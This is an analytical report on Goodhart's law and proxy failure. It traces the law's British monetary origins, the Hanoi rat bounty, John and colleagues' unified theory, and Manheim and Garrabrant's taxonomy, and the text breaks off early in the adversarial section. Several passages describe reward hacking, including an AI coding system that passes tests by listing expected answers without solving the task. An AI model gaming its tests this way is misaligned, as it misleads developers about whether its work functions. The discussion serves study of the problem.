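# Goodhart's Law as a General Phenomenon: Do Reward Hacking, Bubbles and Metric Gaming Share One Cause?

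## Goodhart's law, metric gaming, reward hacking and bubbles

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, who made a half-joking remark about monetary statistics in 1975. Writers have since applied the idea well beyond central banking, to teaching to the test, military body counts, search rankings, scientific publishing and machine learning.

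This report covers three failures that people often treat as examples of Goodhart's law. Metric gaming is raising a score in ways that do nothing for the purpose the score is meant to serve. Reward hacking is when an AI system scores highly on its reward or test without doing what its designers wanted. A bubble is an asset price that stays well above fundamental value, which is the worth of the asset's expected future payments. Some writers think all three share one cause, while others think the name groups largely unrelated things. The sentence most people quote as Goodhart's law is not Goodhart's and makes a different claim from his.

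### What went wrong with the British money figures

In the late 1960s the Bank of England wanted to know whether the demand for money was predictable. Suppose households and firms hold an amount of money that depends in a steady way on incomes, prices and interest rates. A central bank can then manage the growth of money by moving interest rates, and has no need to tell banks how much they may lend. Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett estimated the relationship in 1970 and found it "quite stable", as Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career. In its basic form the Bank's model was

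ln M* = a₀ + a₁ ln Y + a₂ ln P + a₃ ln r

where M* is the money people want to hold, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is an interest rate. Actual holdings then close part of the gap to M* each quarter. The statistical regularity is the steadiness of the a's: estimate them on past data, and they should still hold next year.

The Bank used this finding as one argument for ending the direct credit controls that had bound the main banks, more or less continuously, since 1939. The 1971 reform removed the ceilings on lending, and the big clearing banks gave up their agreements on interest rates and began bidding against each other for large deposits. According to Goodhart, the bidding became so fierce that some borrowers could arguably profit from "round-tripping", which meant taking out a bank loan and immediately depositing the money at a higher rate. Round-tripping increases the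 money stock even though nobody has earned or bought anything.

The equations then failed, some worse than others. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank research paper by Hacche, fitted them to data from late 1963 to the autumn of 1971 and checked them against the next ten quarters. For broad money, or M3, which includes interest-bearing deposits, the equation predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of those nine, it missed by more than twice its standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty if the equation still holds. The equation for narrow money, M1, missed by that much in only two quarters. The test was also fairly lenient, since each forecast looked a single quarter ahead and started from the previous quarter's actual figure.

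Hacche accepted that the M3 equation might have omitted some factor, or that the estimates might have been biased from the start, but he thought the reform mattered most. When he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit (tradable receipts that banks had started issuing for large sums), M3's behaviour was easier to explain. Critics of the Bank argued more simply that policy had been too loose and had created too much money. Goodhart still thinks the change of regime explains a large part of M3's behaviour.

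Goodhart noticed that this had happened abroad too. Equations for money demand broke down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and almost everywhere they failed worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

This is thin evidence for a law. In his own later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and he grants that the oil shock and inflation of those years would have weakened the relationships anyway. Each central bank had also tended to choose the aggregate with the steadiest record so far. Because the best record in a group usually owes something to luck, the chosen aggregate would probably have become somewhat less reliable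 even if no one had used it to guide policy.

That later account refers to monetary "targets", but according to the historical chapter *The 1981 Budget*, the Chancellor, Denis Healey, announced a target for M3 in July 1976, a year after Goodhart spoke. In 1972 and 1973 M3 was the Bank's preferred gauge, and banks earned nothing by raising M3 itself. The rules changed, behaviour changed with them, and an old correlation stopped holding, so the law's founding case fits poorly with the usual picture of people cheating on a score.

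### Two sentences under one name

Goodhart made the remark that became his law in *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in 1984), a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, credits the paper with the first reference to the law. In the standard wording, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart's 1997 recollection is narrower, because the pressure comes from a government, and stronger, because the regularity "will collapse", without "tend to".

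The popular version came two decades later, from another discipline. Keith Hoskin, writing about the history of accountability, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took it up the next year in a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge, published as *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. She gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less useful for judging a particular student the more everyone expects students to get one.

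Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two quantities. M3 remained an accurate count of the deposits it covered, but its link to incomes and interest rates broke, so policymakers could no longer use M3 to judge them. Strathern's sentence is about the measure itself and the people judged by it. It also drops Goodhart's hedge, so read literally it means that making any measure a target ruins it, which is a much broader claim than any Goodhart had data for.

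Goodhart's law is often confused with Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell. Campbell's law states that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. In *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, the blogger alexwlchan explains that Goodhart's law (in Strathern's wording) describes what happens to the value of the measure, while Campbell's law describes what the measure does to the people and institutions under it. For example, a test score can become uninformative even if the teaching stays as good as before, but Campbell's concern is that the teaching gets worse.

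The economist Robert Lucas published the Lucas critique, which concerns forecasting, in 1976. He argued that past statistical relationships reflect how people behaved under the policies of the time. When the policy changes, people have reason to behave differently, so forecasters can't use the old relationship to predict the new policy's effects. Lucas supported this with theory, and in his version forecasters can avoid the problem by modelling the motives that stay the same when policy changes. Goodhart says that his law contains the core of the critique but is somewhat more general, because it also covers the authorities. Once they have set a target, they want to be seen to hit it, and may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation when they notice it.

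Campbell probably had the idea before Goodhart, in formulations that go back to 1969. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that Campbell's law arguably has precedence. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) says that Campbell seems to have found the idea first, and it treats Goodhart's remark as a precursor of the Lucas critique. The two men arrived at the idea independently, Campbell by looking at participants who exploit a metric and Goodhart by looking at an inference that fails when the rules change.

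### The Hanoi rat bounty

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with the rat hunt in colonial Hanoi, drawing on the work of the historian Michael Vann.

In the spring of 1902, French officials who feared bubonic plague offered rat catchers a reward for every dead rat. Deliveries grew exponentially, yet the population underground seemed no smaller. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials switched to paying for tails and opened the scheme to all residents at one cent a tail. Thousands of tails came in, but people began to notice live rats without tails, which the hunters had perhaps released to breed. Some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the officials cancelled the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless stock and the rat population surged.

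The **goal** is what a person or system is trying to bring about, in this case fewer rats. The **proxy** is a measurable stand-in for the goal, on which rewards or selection depend. In Hanoi it was first corpses, then tails. The **regulator**, which economists would call the "principal", is whoever or whatever rewards or selects on the proxy, here the colonial government. The **agents** are those whom the regulator rewards or selects, here the rat catchers and later the residents in general. **Optimisation pressure** is how strongly rewards, selection or search push the proxy upward. It rose in Hanoi when the officials let the whole city take part.

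The proxy's relationship to the goal changed at each stage of the story. When officials paid for corpses, each payment at least corresponded to one dead rat, but the count was a poor measure of how many were left. Paying for tails removed even that link to dead rats, since a rat can lose its tail and live. Farming then reversed the relationship, so that more tails meant more rats. John and colleagues call any such divergence between proxy and goal **proxy failure**, whether partial or total.

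They also name the condition that an agent must have more than one way to produce the proxy. A resident of Hanoi could get a tail by killing a wild rat, by cutting off a wild rat's tail and letting it go, or by breeding rats. If killing a wild rat had been the only way, the bounty on tails would have achieved what the officials wanted, at least to a limited extent.

### The same words for AI systems and for markets

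These definitions don't require the agent to have intentions, or even a mind, which matters for reward hacking. A developer might train a program to write software by scoring each attempt on how many automatic tests it passes. The goal is working software and the proxy is the number of passes. An attempt that contains only a list of the answers the tests check for, with no real solution, gets full marks. The training process, which is the regulator here, then makes such attempts more likely, even if nobody planned it. In John and colleagues' scheme, the agents in this example are the candidate strategies that training selects among, as the Hanoi scheme selected among ways of getting tails.

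The boom that broke the M3 equation also provides an example of a bubble. Goodhart writes that house and property prices in Britain ran out of control in 1972 and 1973. They collapsed towards the end of 1973, which led to a crisis among the smaller "fringe" banks and a rescue known as the "lifeboat". If "bubble" is the right word, a buyer in early 1973 paid far more than the building's future rents would turn out to justify.

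This case is harder to fit to the vocabulary. One can call the price a proxy for the building's worth, but no official was paying a bounty on high prices, and it is unclear who the regulator would be or whose goal the price was supposed to serve. Goodhart mentions the property boom alongside his law but does not offer it as an instance. The long table of examples in John and colleagues' paper includes body counts in Vietnam, peacocks, addiction and companies that pursue profit in markets, but not asset-price bubbles. Whether bubbles belong on the list depends partly on which model of a bubble one accepts.

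### Three things "the same phenomenon" could mean

People who say that metric gaming, reward hacking and bubbles are all "Goodhart" may be making any of three claims, which differ considerably in strength.

The weakest claim is that the cases have a **shared pattern**. In each, a measure that once tracked something of value rises while the thing itself does not. Describing the cases is enough to establish this, and it is compatible with almost any view of why they happen.

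The stronger claim of a **shared structure** is that one abstract model, with the same parts in the same relations, describes all the cases, so a result proved about the model holds for each of them. Anyone making this claim has to produce the model and show that its parts correspond to something real in every case, including the awkward ones.

The strongest claim is that all three failures have a **shared cause**, a single condition whose removal would prevent them all. A shared structure does not guarantee a shared cause. A pendulum and a simple electrical circuit can obey the same equation, but oil, which reduces friction in the pendulum, would not help the circuit. Similarly, a single model might describe both rat bounties in Hanoi and property booms in London, even if the condition that needed fixing in Hanoi had no counterpart in London.

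There are three main views on how far the likeness goes. The first is that all three phenomena share a single mechanism. John and colleagues argue for a version of this view, in which rewarding or selecting on an imperfect proxy always creates pressure that tends to push the proxy and the regulator's goal apart, and the two diverge unless something in the system holds that pressure back.

The second answer is that Goodhart's law is one name for several mechanisms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, announced Manheim and Garrabrant's paper in a post, *New paper* (2018), which says that the law "is not a single phenomenon" and has at least four mechanisms.

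The third answer is that the failures are separate errors of judgement, which people label "Goodhart" afterwards. An official wrote a careless bounty, an engineer specified the wrong reward, and investors misjudged what a building was worth. Someone who holds this view can accept that the cases share a pattern and still expect to learn nothing about house prices from the rat bounty.

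## The view that one mechanism produces all three

John and colleagues, whose paper opens with the Hanoi rat bounty, make the fullest case for a single mechanism. A neuroscientist, an economist, an ecologist and a researcher who studies both the brain and science itself, they met almost weekly for more than three years before they felt sure they were all talking about the same thing. In their view, the same mechanism is at work in school tests, machine learning, drug addiction and peacocks' tails. Their claim that imperfect proxies come under pressure rests on the premise that a regulator with a goal can rarely do without a proxy.

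The journal, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, prints long theoretical papers together with short critiques by other researchers. This paper received 20 commentaries from 35 authors, and John and colleagues answered them in 2024.

### Why regulators end up using proxies

A regulator could avoid the whole problem by rewarding the goal directly. John and colleagues give three reasons why this is usually impossible.

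One is limited legibility, meaning that regulators can't observe most goals directly. Officials in Hanoi couldn't continuously count the city's rats. Even with a perfect count, they would not have known whom to pay, because a fall in the population would not show who had killed the rats, and residents could have left the killing to their neighbours.

Regulators are also limited in what they can predict. A perfect proxy for a complex goal would have to reflect every consequence of everything an agent might do, including in situations that have never come up. For example, a regulator who pays for rat tails to reduce the number of rats may not foresee that people will farm rats to collect the payment.

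Finally, regulators have to choose between options. If a regulator ranks them consistently (so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C), it behaves as if it had given each option a single score. The score can summarize a lot of information, but it is still one number. The paper grants that not every goal can be expressed this way.

The argument depends less on the need to choose than on the limits on legibility and prediction, which are probably sufficient on their own. It is hard to think of a regulator who faces neither limit. Having to rank everything on one scale doesn't make the scale wrong, since a regulator who could see and foresee everything could score options by the goal itself. Commentaries by Sacco and by Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also question whether regulators need to be consistent. A body, for example, might track thirst and hunger separately and never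 combine them into one score. John and colleagues accept this, but maintain that any regulator who does choose consistently is in effect using one score, and that agents can game a composite score too.

### Where the pressure comes from

According to John and colleagues, an imperfect proxy creates pressure only if two conditions hold. First, the feedback must have consequences for the agents, and the pressure grows with the stakes. Second, the agents must have several ways to produce the proxy, as the tail hunters of Hanoi did, including some that bypass the goal. John and colleagues call such a system complex.

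They draw this as a diagram with three groups of causes. The group c1 contains whatever advances the goal without affecting the proxy, c2 contains whatever raises both, and c3 contains whatever raises the proxy alone. In one of their examples, Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its typists by the keystroke. Typing letters belongs to c2, because it produces both keystrokes and useful documents. Checking a letter for mistakes would belong to c1. Some typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key repeatedly, which belongs to c3. The firm wanted to encourage c2, but it paid just as much for keystrokes from c3, and effort spent on c3 may be taken from c1. The diagram needs an extra arrow for Hanoi, because breeding rats for their tails damaged the goal directly.

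The argument now depends on which causes of the proxy the agents move towards. If typing real letters were the easiest way to run up keystrokes, paying by the keystroke would produce letters. John and colleagues write that actions which serve only the proxy "often seem to be cheaper". One reason to expect this is that the easiest way to raise a proxy can never be harder than the easiest way that also serves the goal, since the agent could choose either. But the two can be equally easy, and then there is no pressure away from the goal. John and colleagues hypothesize that such ties become less likely as a system grows more complex and offers more ways to raise the proxy, but they say that nobody has rigorously tested this.

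So the step from "imperfect proxy" to "pressure" depends on a plausible generalisation about costs. The argument does not fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that the pressure arises "whenever" a regulator rewards or selects on an imperfect proxy.

Agents can discover c3 without reasoning. If their behaviour varies at random and the regulator keeps whatever raises the proxy, the process will eventually come across c3. It will also tend to drift towards circumstances where the old correlation no longer holds, since the proxy is often easiest to raise there.

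### What holds the pressure back

Oliver Braganza, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview for the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that the pressure need not make a measure useless. The paper describes several things that can keep a measure useful.

Some proxies, which biologists call index signals, depend so directly on the goal that agents can't fake them. In other cases the regulator responds to gaming by requiring a higher score. Early in human pregnancy, for instance, embryos produce a hormone that mimics one the mother's body once used as a sign that an embryo was viable. Over evolutionary time, embryos have come to produce very large amounts of it, and mothers have come to require those amounts. This inflation wastes resources, but a proxy can sometimes stay informative because fitter agents may still produce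 more of it than others.

John and colleagues consider selection on the regulator the most important constraint. Suppose a company wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by the number of calls they make. Staff can then cut every call short to make more of them, and revenue falls. Managers have a reason to stop this because the company competes in a market and may go bankrupt if they don't. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade, in which pressure at the top of a hierarchy limits how far proxies can drift at every level below.

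These qualifications make the theory more believable but also harder to test, because any proxy's failure can be attributed to the pressure and any proxy's success to some constraint. Testing it requires identifying in advance where the constraints are weak. John and colleagues make one such prediction, that failure should go furthest where regulators themselves face little selection, as in some public institutions and in planned economies. They illustrate it with an old and probably invented story about a Soviet factory that made millions of useless, flimsy nails when the state rewarded it by number, and a single gigantic nail when the state rewarded it by weight.

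Their examples are mixed, though. They also cite Wells Fargo, an American bank in a competitive market, where sales incentives led staff to open accounts without customers' knowledge. They suggest that such failures can persist inside firms because the market has not yet had time to correct them. That may be right, but without an estimate of how long correction should take, this explanation could be used to dismiss almost any counterexample.

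### Failure without anyone cheating

Burns (2024), in *Proxies, heuristics, and goal alignment*, comes close to saying that the real cause is a conflict between people, which proxies only reveal. He compares proxies with mental shortcuts. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ease of recall is an imperfect proxy for frequency, and heavy news coverage can distort it, but it doesn't seem to get worse the more people rely on it. Burns attributes this to a person's memory having no aims that conflict with making a good judgement. The residents of Hanoi had conflicting aims, and he suspects that the bounty would have worked reasonably well if they had wanted fewer rats as much as the officials did.

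The comparison supports John and colleagues on one point, because a proxy without consequential feedback did not degrade. It also suggests a rival diagnosis, in which aligning people's goals is the remedy and the choice of proxy matters less. John and colleagues agree that shared goals help, but they deny that a proxy degrades only when intentions conflict, and they rely on cases in which the agents have no intentions.

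Addiction is the case they develop furthest. The brain uses dopamine signals as a rough proxy for value when it decides which activities deserve time and attention. In their scheme, the regulator is the brain circuit that sets these priorities, the goal is the person's wellbeing or fitness, and the agents are patterns of neural activity that represent possible actions and compete for influence. Many addictive drugs act directly on the dopamine system, so the proxy rises although nothing valuable has happened, and the brain strengthens the patterns that lead to taking the drug. The system also becomes less sensitive to dopamine over time, so the person needs larger doses and other activities lose their appeal. No deception is involved, and natural selection could not have prepared the brain for every chemical a person might take.

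Sexual signals work similarly. In many species of fish and birds, females prefer redder males, possibly because red pigments take a lot of resources to produce or are closely tied to good health. Some male fish have evolved a different red pigment that may take fewer resources, and some male birds have feather structures that make the same amount of pigment look brighter. Females can't always tell the difference. The males don't need to plan this, because those that look redder leave more offspring.

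Both examples are open to dispute. Some economists hold that an addict's behaviour shows what the addict prefers, and on that definition the proxy can't have failed. Many biologists expect natural selection to weed out misleading signals, leaving mostly honest ones. Still, the examples make it plausible that selection alone, without any scheming, can make a proxy diverge from a goal. A theory that covers AI training depends on this, because it treats candidate strategies as agents.

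### Who decides what the goal is

If the agents need no intentions and the regulator can be a brain circuit or a population of peahens, it is less clear whose goal has gone unmet. Several commentators raised this problem. Nonacs argued that a peahen's true goal already includes having attractive offspring, so a showy tail serves that goal well and nothing has failed. John and colleagues replied that no single goal is correct. They hold that proxy failure exists only relative to a choice of regulator, goal and agent, and they grant that one can always describe a system by a goal for which there is no failure.

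This is a large concession for a theory meant to identify one natural phenomenon. The officials in Hanoi announced what they wanted, so a historian can check whether they got it. With peahens and markets, the analyst has to supply the goal, so whether there is a failure depends partly on which goal the analyst chooses.

In a commentary that John and colleagues quote and paraphrase, Pernu rejects talk of goals and agents as misleading. He prefers control theory, the branch of engineering that studies systems which steer towards a target state, as a thermostat does. In addiction, he writes, "from the perspective of the dopamine system there's a success". The failure appears only in the larger system that contains it, and he suggests that this larger system is always the right one to judge by. John and colleagues answer that a target state is just a goal under another name. They also give a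 good counterexample to his rule. When a company makes money by getting its customers addicted, the market is the larger system, but the customers' own goals are arguably the ones that should count.

Bartlett (2024), in *An updated perspective on teleonomy*, thinks that the theory treats two different kinds of selection as one. A person can choose an action that brings no benefit yet because they expect it to bring one later, whereas natural selection can only favor what is useful now. He adds that selection removes bad proxies but can't create new ones. John and colleagues reply that they never meant to equate the two processes, only to point out a "functional equivalence" that lets proxies fail in both.

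That answers the charge, but Bartlett's distinction still matters. A rat farmer in Hanoi has to house and feed rats before selling any tails, which makes sense only if the farmer expects the bounty to continue. A process without foresight would arrive at rat farming only if each step towards it happened to be rewarded. So agents with and without foresight will probably find different exploits, at different speeds, even if they are under the same abstract pressure.

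Proxies can also turn into goals. *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (Ainslie, 2024) argues that natural selection is far too slow to guide daily choices, so people choose by what they find rewarding, and a proxy for a distant or abstract aim can become rewarding in itself. Ainslie compares such proxies to fiat currencies, which have value only because people accept them. John and colleagues agree and give the example of money, which people first want as a means of survival and may later pursue for its own sake. The idea of proxy failure hardly applies to someone who pursues money this way, because the money no longer stands for anything else they want.

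### Open and closed failure

Commentators who thought they were supplying further examples raised a more damaging problem. Kapeller and colleagues, as quoted in the response, observed that optimisation is "not the only way in which proxies can fail". In academic publishing, one of their cases, a journal's profitability is a poor guide to whether the journal advances knowledge. This is because profitability belongs to a commercial system with different aims, not because researchers pursued it.

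John and colleagues responded by distinguishing two kinds of proxy failure. In **open proxy failure**, the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to anyone optimising it, while in **closed proxy failure**, optimising the proxy makes it worse. Their original theory covered only closed failure, but they widened the term because so many commentators had used it for both.

Open and closed failures call for opposite responses. In a commentary, Szocik objects that quotas for women and minorities leave much sexism and racism untouched. John and colleagues point out that this describes an open failure, and the sensible response to a proxy that helps but doesn't reach far enough may be to use it more widely. If quotas caused a backlash or made institutions complacent, the failure would be closed, and relying on them more would tend to make it worse.

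The distinction also weakens the case for a single mechanism. Researchers in many fields read a description of proxy failure and recognised it in their own work, but some of the cases they recognised had a different cause. Both kinds of failure look the same, with a high score next to a disappointing result. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the proxy tracked the goal better before people or processes began to optimise it, and the paper gives that evidence for few of its examples.

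Real cases are also hard to sort, because the same case can be classified differently depending on the goal assumed. Higgins and colleagues complained that psychologists often rely on tests without good evidence that the tests measure what they are supposed to. The response classifies this as open failure if the goal is to understand the mind. If the goal is to communicate valid findings, it classifies the same practice as closed failure, because competition for space in journals favours simple scores over accurate ones.

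Browning and Veit (2024), in *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure*, describe a field that long judged animals' lives by signs of stress, such as hormone levels. They blame incentives for making these measures worse. But measures of stress would leave out pleasure even if no one had ever optimised them, so it seems at least partly open whether incentives explain the measures' flaws, although Browning and Veit treat the question as settled.

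Reward hacking raises a similar difficulty. The coding tests described earlier would always have accepted a bare list of answers, which makes the failure seem open. But among the ordinary attempts early in training, passing the tests may well correlate with working software. Training then breaks that correlation by favouring attempts that pass without working. On this reading the failure is closed, but it depends on a flaw the tests had from the start. The same goes for the typists, since nobody could have exploited the keystroke count if it had been a perfect proxy.

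### Whether the commentaries confirm the theory

John and colleagues begin their response by recalling their doubts about the whole project. Economists, ecologists and AI researchers each have a large literature on something like proxy failure, and if it were all one phenomenon, somebody should have said so already. The similarities might have been superficial, or a theory that tried to explain everything might explain nothing. But specialists might also have missed the connection because they can't easily read one another's work. John and colleagues treated criticism from experts in each field as the test, and they conclude that the commentaries have confirmed their main proposition.

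The commentaries are weaker evidence than that. Their new examples show that the pattern is widespread, which hardly anyone disputed, but not that one mechanism produces it, especially since the authors had to classify several of the examples as open failures. Researchers chose whether to submit a commentary and the editors chose which to print, so the contributors' enthusiasm is little evidence of what others in their fields think.

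In one sense the theory does identify a shared cause, which is that agents' scores have consequences. If they had none, agents would have no reason to raise them, and closed failure should stop in every field. But the proxy would then no longer guide anyone's behaviour, so the regulator would lose its benefit too. A shared cause would be more useful if a regulator could remove it while still using the proxy to guide behaviour, and the paper doesn't name one that applies in all its fields.

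### Markets are on the list and bubbles are not

The paper's table lists two dozen examples, but the paper covers the three failures in this report very unevenly, with metric gaming getting the most attention. AI has four rows, including social media feeds and search engines, but John and colleagues say a full analysis of AI is beyond their paper's scope and refer readers to other work. For markets, the table lists companies as the agents, the market as the regulator, profit and GDP as the proxies, and prosperity and wellbeing as the goal. The market failures the paper discusses are ones like pollution, where a company's profit leaves out costs that fall on other people. Bubbles are not in the table, and they are a different kind of failure, because the price is a misleading measure even of what the asset will pay its owner.

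The paper's table includes Goodhart's own case, with banks and traders as the agents and the government as the regulator, and the paper describes it as an incentive scheme that the agents gamed. But banks earned nothing by raising M3 itself, so the case doesn't meet the condition about consequences for the agents. The proposed mechanism may therefore not cover the episode that gave the law its name.

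An earlier work by one of the four authors comes closest to addressing bubbles. Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, lists "financial crises" among the failures that people have blamed on competition for income and profit. He notes that the long-term costs of excessive risk-taking play only a minor part in that competition. This could help explain why banks lend recklessly before a crash, but it doesn't yet explain why buyers pay more for a house than its future rents are worth.

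### The missing formal model

Braganza also built a mathematical model, which shows what a precise version of the theory might look like and how much it has to assume. He pictures every possible practice as a direction on a flat surface, with one axis for the proxy and another for the goal. The information that the proxy carries about the goal is

i = cos(g)

where g is the angle between the two axes. The number i says how much good a practice does if it aims purely at the proxy. At 0 degrees i is 1, and chasing the proxy is the same as serving the goal. At 60 degrees i is 0.5, so a unit of pure proxy-chasing still yields half a unit of the goal. At 90 degrees it yields nothing, and beyond that it does damage.

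Simulated people then compete. Each has some talent, a practice that leans more towards the proxy or the goal, and some moral wish to do the job well. In each round, they decide how hard to work after seeing how everyone else is scoring. Those who score too low risk being permanently replaced by slightly altered copies of the winners. Over many rounds, practices lean further towards the proxy until they settle around a level that depends on how much information the proxy carries and how strong the moral motive is, while fiercer competition seems mainly to affect how practices change over time.

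The model gives a specific reason why proxies in competitive professions might drift without becoming worthless. But it describes competition between people who want to do their job well. The Hanoi bounty didn't make neighbours compete, since it paid one cent for every tail no matter how many others brought in, and neural patterns have no wish to do their job well. Applying the model to the other cases would require removing or reinterpreting several of its parts.

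The 2023 paper doesn't offer a more general replacement. In their conclusion, John and colleagues write that existing formal models tend to be specific to one field, that it is unclear how these models relate to one another, and that they don't know what a formal model of their unified mechanism would look like. They also wonder whether the usual approach in economics and ecology, working out where a system comes to rest, suits a process that may never settle. When the University of Bonn asked how he would substantiate the findings, Braganza called them "already pretty solid" and said the next step was to see whether the mathematical models from the different fields could be unified too. Until someone does that, the paper's unified theory consists of a shared vocabulary, a causal diagram and a plausible argument about costs. Together these amount to more than a shared pattern, but they don't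 yet allow anyone to prove a result about typists and apply it to AI training.

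## The view that the law covers several mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant offer a separate formal model for each mechanism, but none that covers all four. Their classification began as *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a forum post by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI. The post illustrated the mechanisms with examples about height and basketball, and the later paper with Manheim added equations and subtypes.

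In the models, a system can be in many possible states, and the regulator wants one with a high goal value, G. The regulator can't observe G, so it relies on a proxy, M, and accepts only states where M reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a Goodhart effect when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between M and G to collapse.

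### Selecting on noise

**Regressional Goodhart** needs nothing more than a slightly inexact proxy. The model is

M = G + noise

where the noise is random and follows a normal curve. High scores are then partly merit and partly luck, and a regulator who selects high scores gets some of each. Height helps in basketball, for example, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer would probably have played worse.

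Suppose a firm interviews 1,000 applicants whose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each applicant's interview score is their true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The two variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 scores is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

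To find out how much of that is real, one can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of language models. When both averages are zero, it reduces to

expected true value = score × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

The two variances are equal here, so half of the score is true value. The firm hires someone worth about 2.3 on average, although the best applicant in the pool was worth about 3.2. The same calculation for other pool sizes gives:

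| Applicants | Top score | True value of the top scorer | Best true value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Harder selection makes the top score more misleading, but it also keeps finding better people. This is why Garrabrant calls the regressional variant by far the most benign. (The reassurance depends on the shape of the noise, and can fail if extreme errors are much more common than under a normal curve.)

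The firm should therefore still hire the top scorer, and improve the interview if it can. Halving the standard deviation of the error would raise the expected value of the hire from 2.3 to about 2.9. To better estimate the hire's actual value, the firm can discount the score or test the winner again with an independent measure.

Discounting doesn't change the ranking when every score is equally noisy, but in some cases it can change which option looks best. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give an example in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. The true value has variance 1, and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal odds. A score of −7 then almost certainly means a true value of 3, while a score of 12 almost certainly means a true value of 2, so the option with the lower score is better. They warn that such corrections are often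 impossible to compute and can be trusted only if their assumptions allow for how the world really is.

### Leaving the familiar range

**Extremal Goodhart** happens when selection pushes the proxy far outside the range in which people observed its relationship with the goal. For example, height is a proxy for basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play.

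Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two subtypes. In model insufficiency, the regulator has learned a simplified version of the true relationship. A straight line can fit a gentle curve well over a short stretch, and then miss badly further along, where terms too small to notice in the data come to dominate. In a change of regime, the regulator may have the relationship exactly right for everything observed so far, but a different one holds beyond some point a:

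G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. A forecaster who had learned how measured wind speed relates to damage would then underestimate the damage from the worst storms. More data from ordinary days could help with model insufficiency, but it wouldn't reveal a new regime.

Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example, illustrated here with added numbers. Suppose the proxy M and the goal G have a correlation of 0.8, and the world only allows states where M² + G² is below 25. When the proxy is 3, the goal averages about 2.4, so selecting for a high proxy works well. When the proxy is 4.9, the goal can be at most about 1. As the proxy approaches 5, the goal must approach 0, which is no better than picking at random. Only an enormous search would find such a state, so a regulator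 who tested the proxy under moderate pressure would have seen no sign of trouble. Demski and Garrabrant find this variant especially frightening for that reason.

The usual remedy is to optimise less hard. Demski and Garrabrant discuss one way to do this, called quantilisation. The regulator starts with a distribution of actions over which it trusts the proxy's average error to be below some amount c. It then chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction f. Even if all the error lies in that fraction, the regulator overestimates its choice by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.01, keeping the top tenth limits the expected overestimate to 0.1, while keeping the top hundredth raises the limit to 1. The method doesn't include a way to find a trusted distribution or estimate c. Shrinking f will also seem to improve the results until, perhaps suddenly, it makes them much worse.

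### Acting on a mere correlate

In **causal Goodhart**, the regulator acts to raise the proxy, and that action breaks the proxy's link to the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller.

The subtypes depend on where the regulator intervenes:

- **On a shared cause.** General skill at taking tests raises pupils' marks on two different exams. A teacher who drills every pupil in that skill removes one reason why the same pupils did well on both, so one mark now says less about the other. The pupils may still be better off than before.
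- **On an intermediary.** An infection causes fever, and the fever shows on a thermometer. A drug that only lowers the fever will improve the reading and leave the infection where it was.
- **On the metric.** A teacher simply changes the marks.

This can happen even if the regulator misunderstands nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant mention someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be correct, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind there.

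A good test for this variant, from Garrabrant, is whether it disappears when the regulator only selects among existing cases. Playing basketball won't make anyone taller, but a person who needs tall helpers could sensibly recruit from a basketball team. A regulator should therefore select rather than intervene where possible, and otherwise check that the proxy causes the goal before trying to raise the proxy. If the regulator misreads the causes but only selects, Manheim and Garrabrant classify the resulting errors as regressional or extremal.

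### When somebody else is optimising too

**Adversarial Goodhart** requires a second agent with different goals, such as an aspiring basketball player who lies about his height. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this category by whether the regulator offers an incentive.

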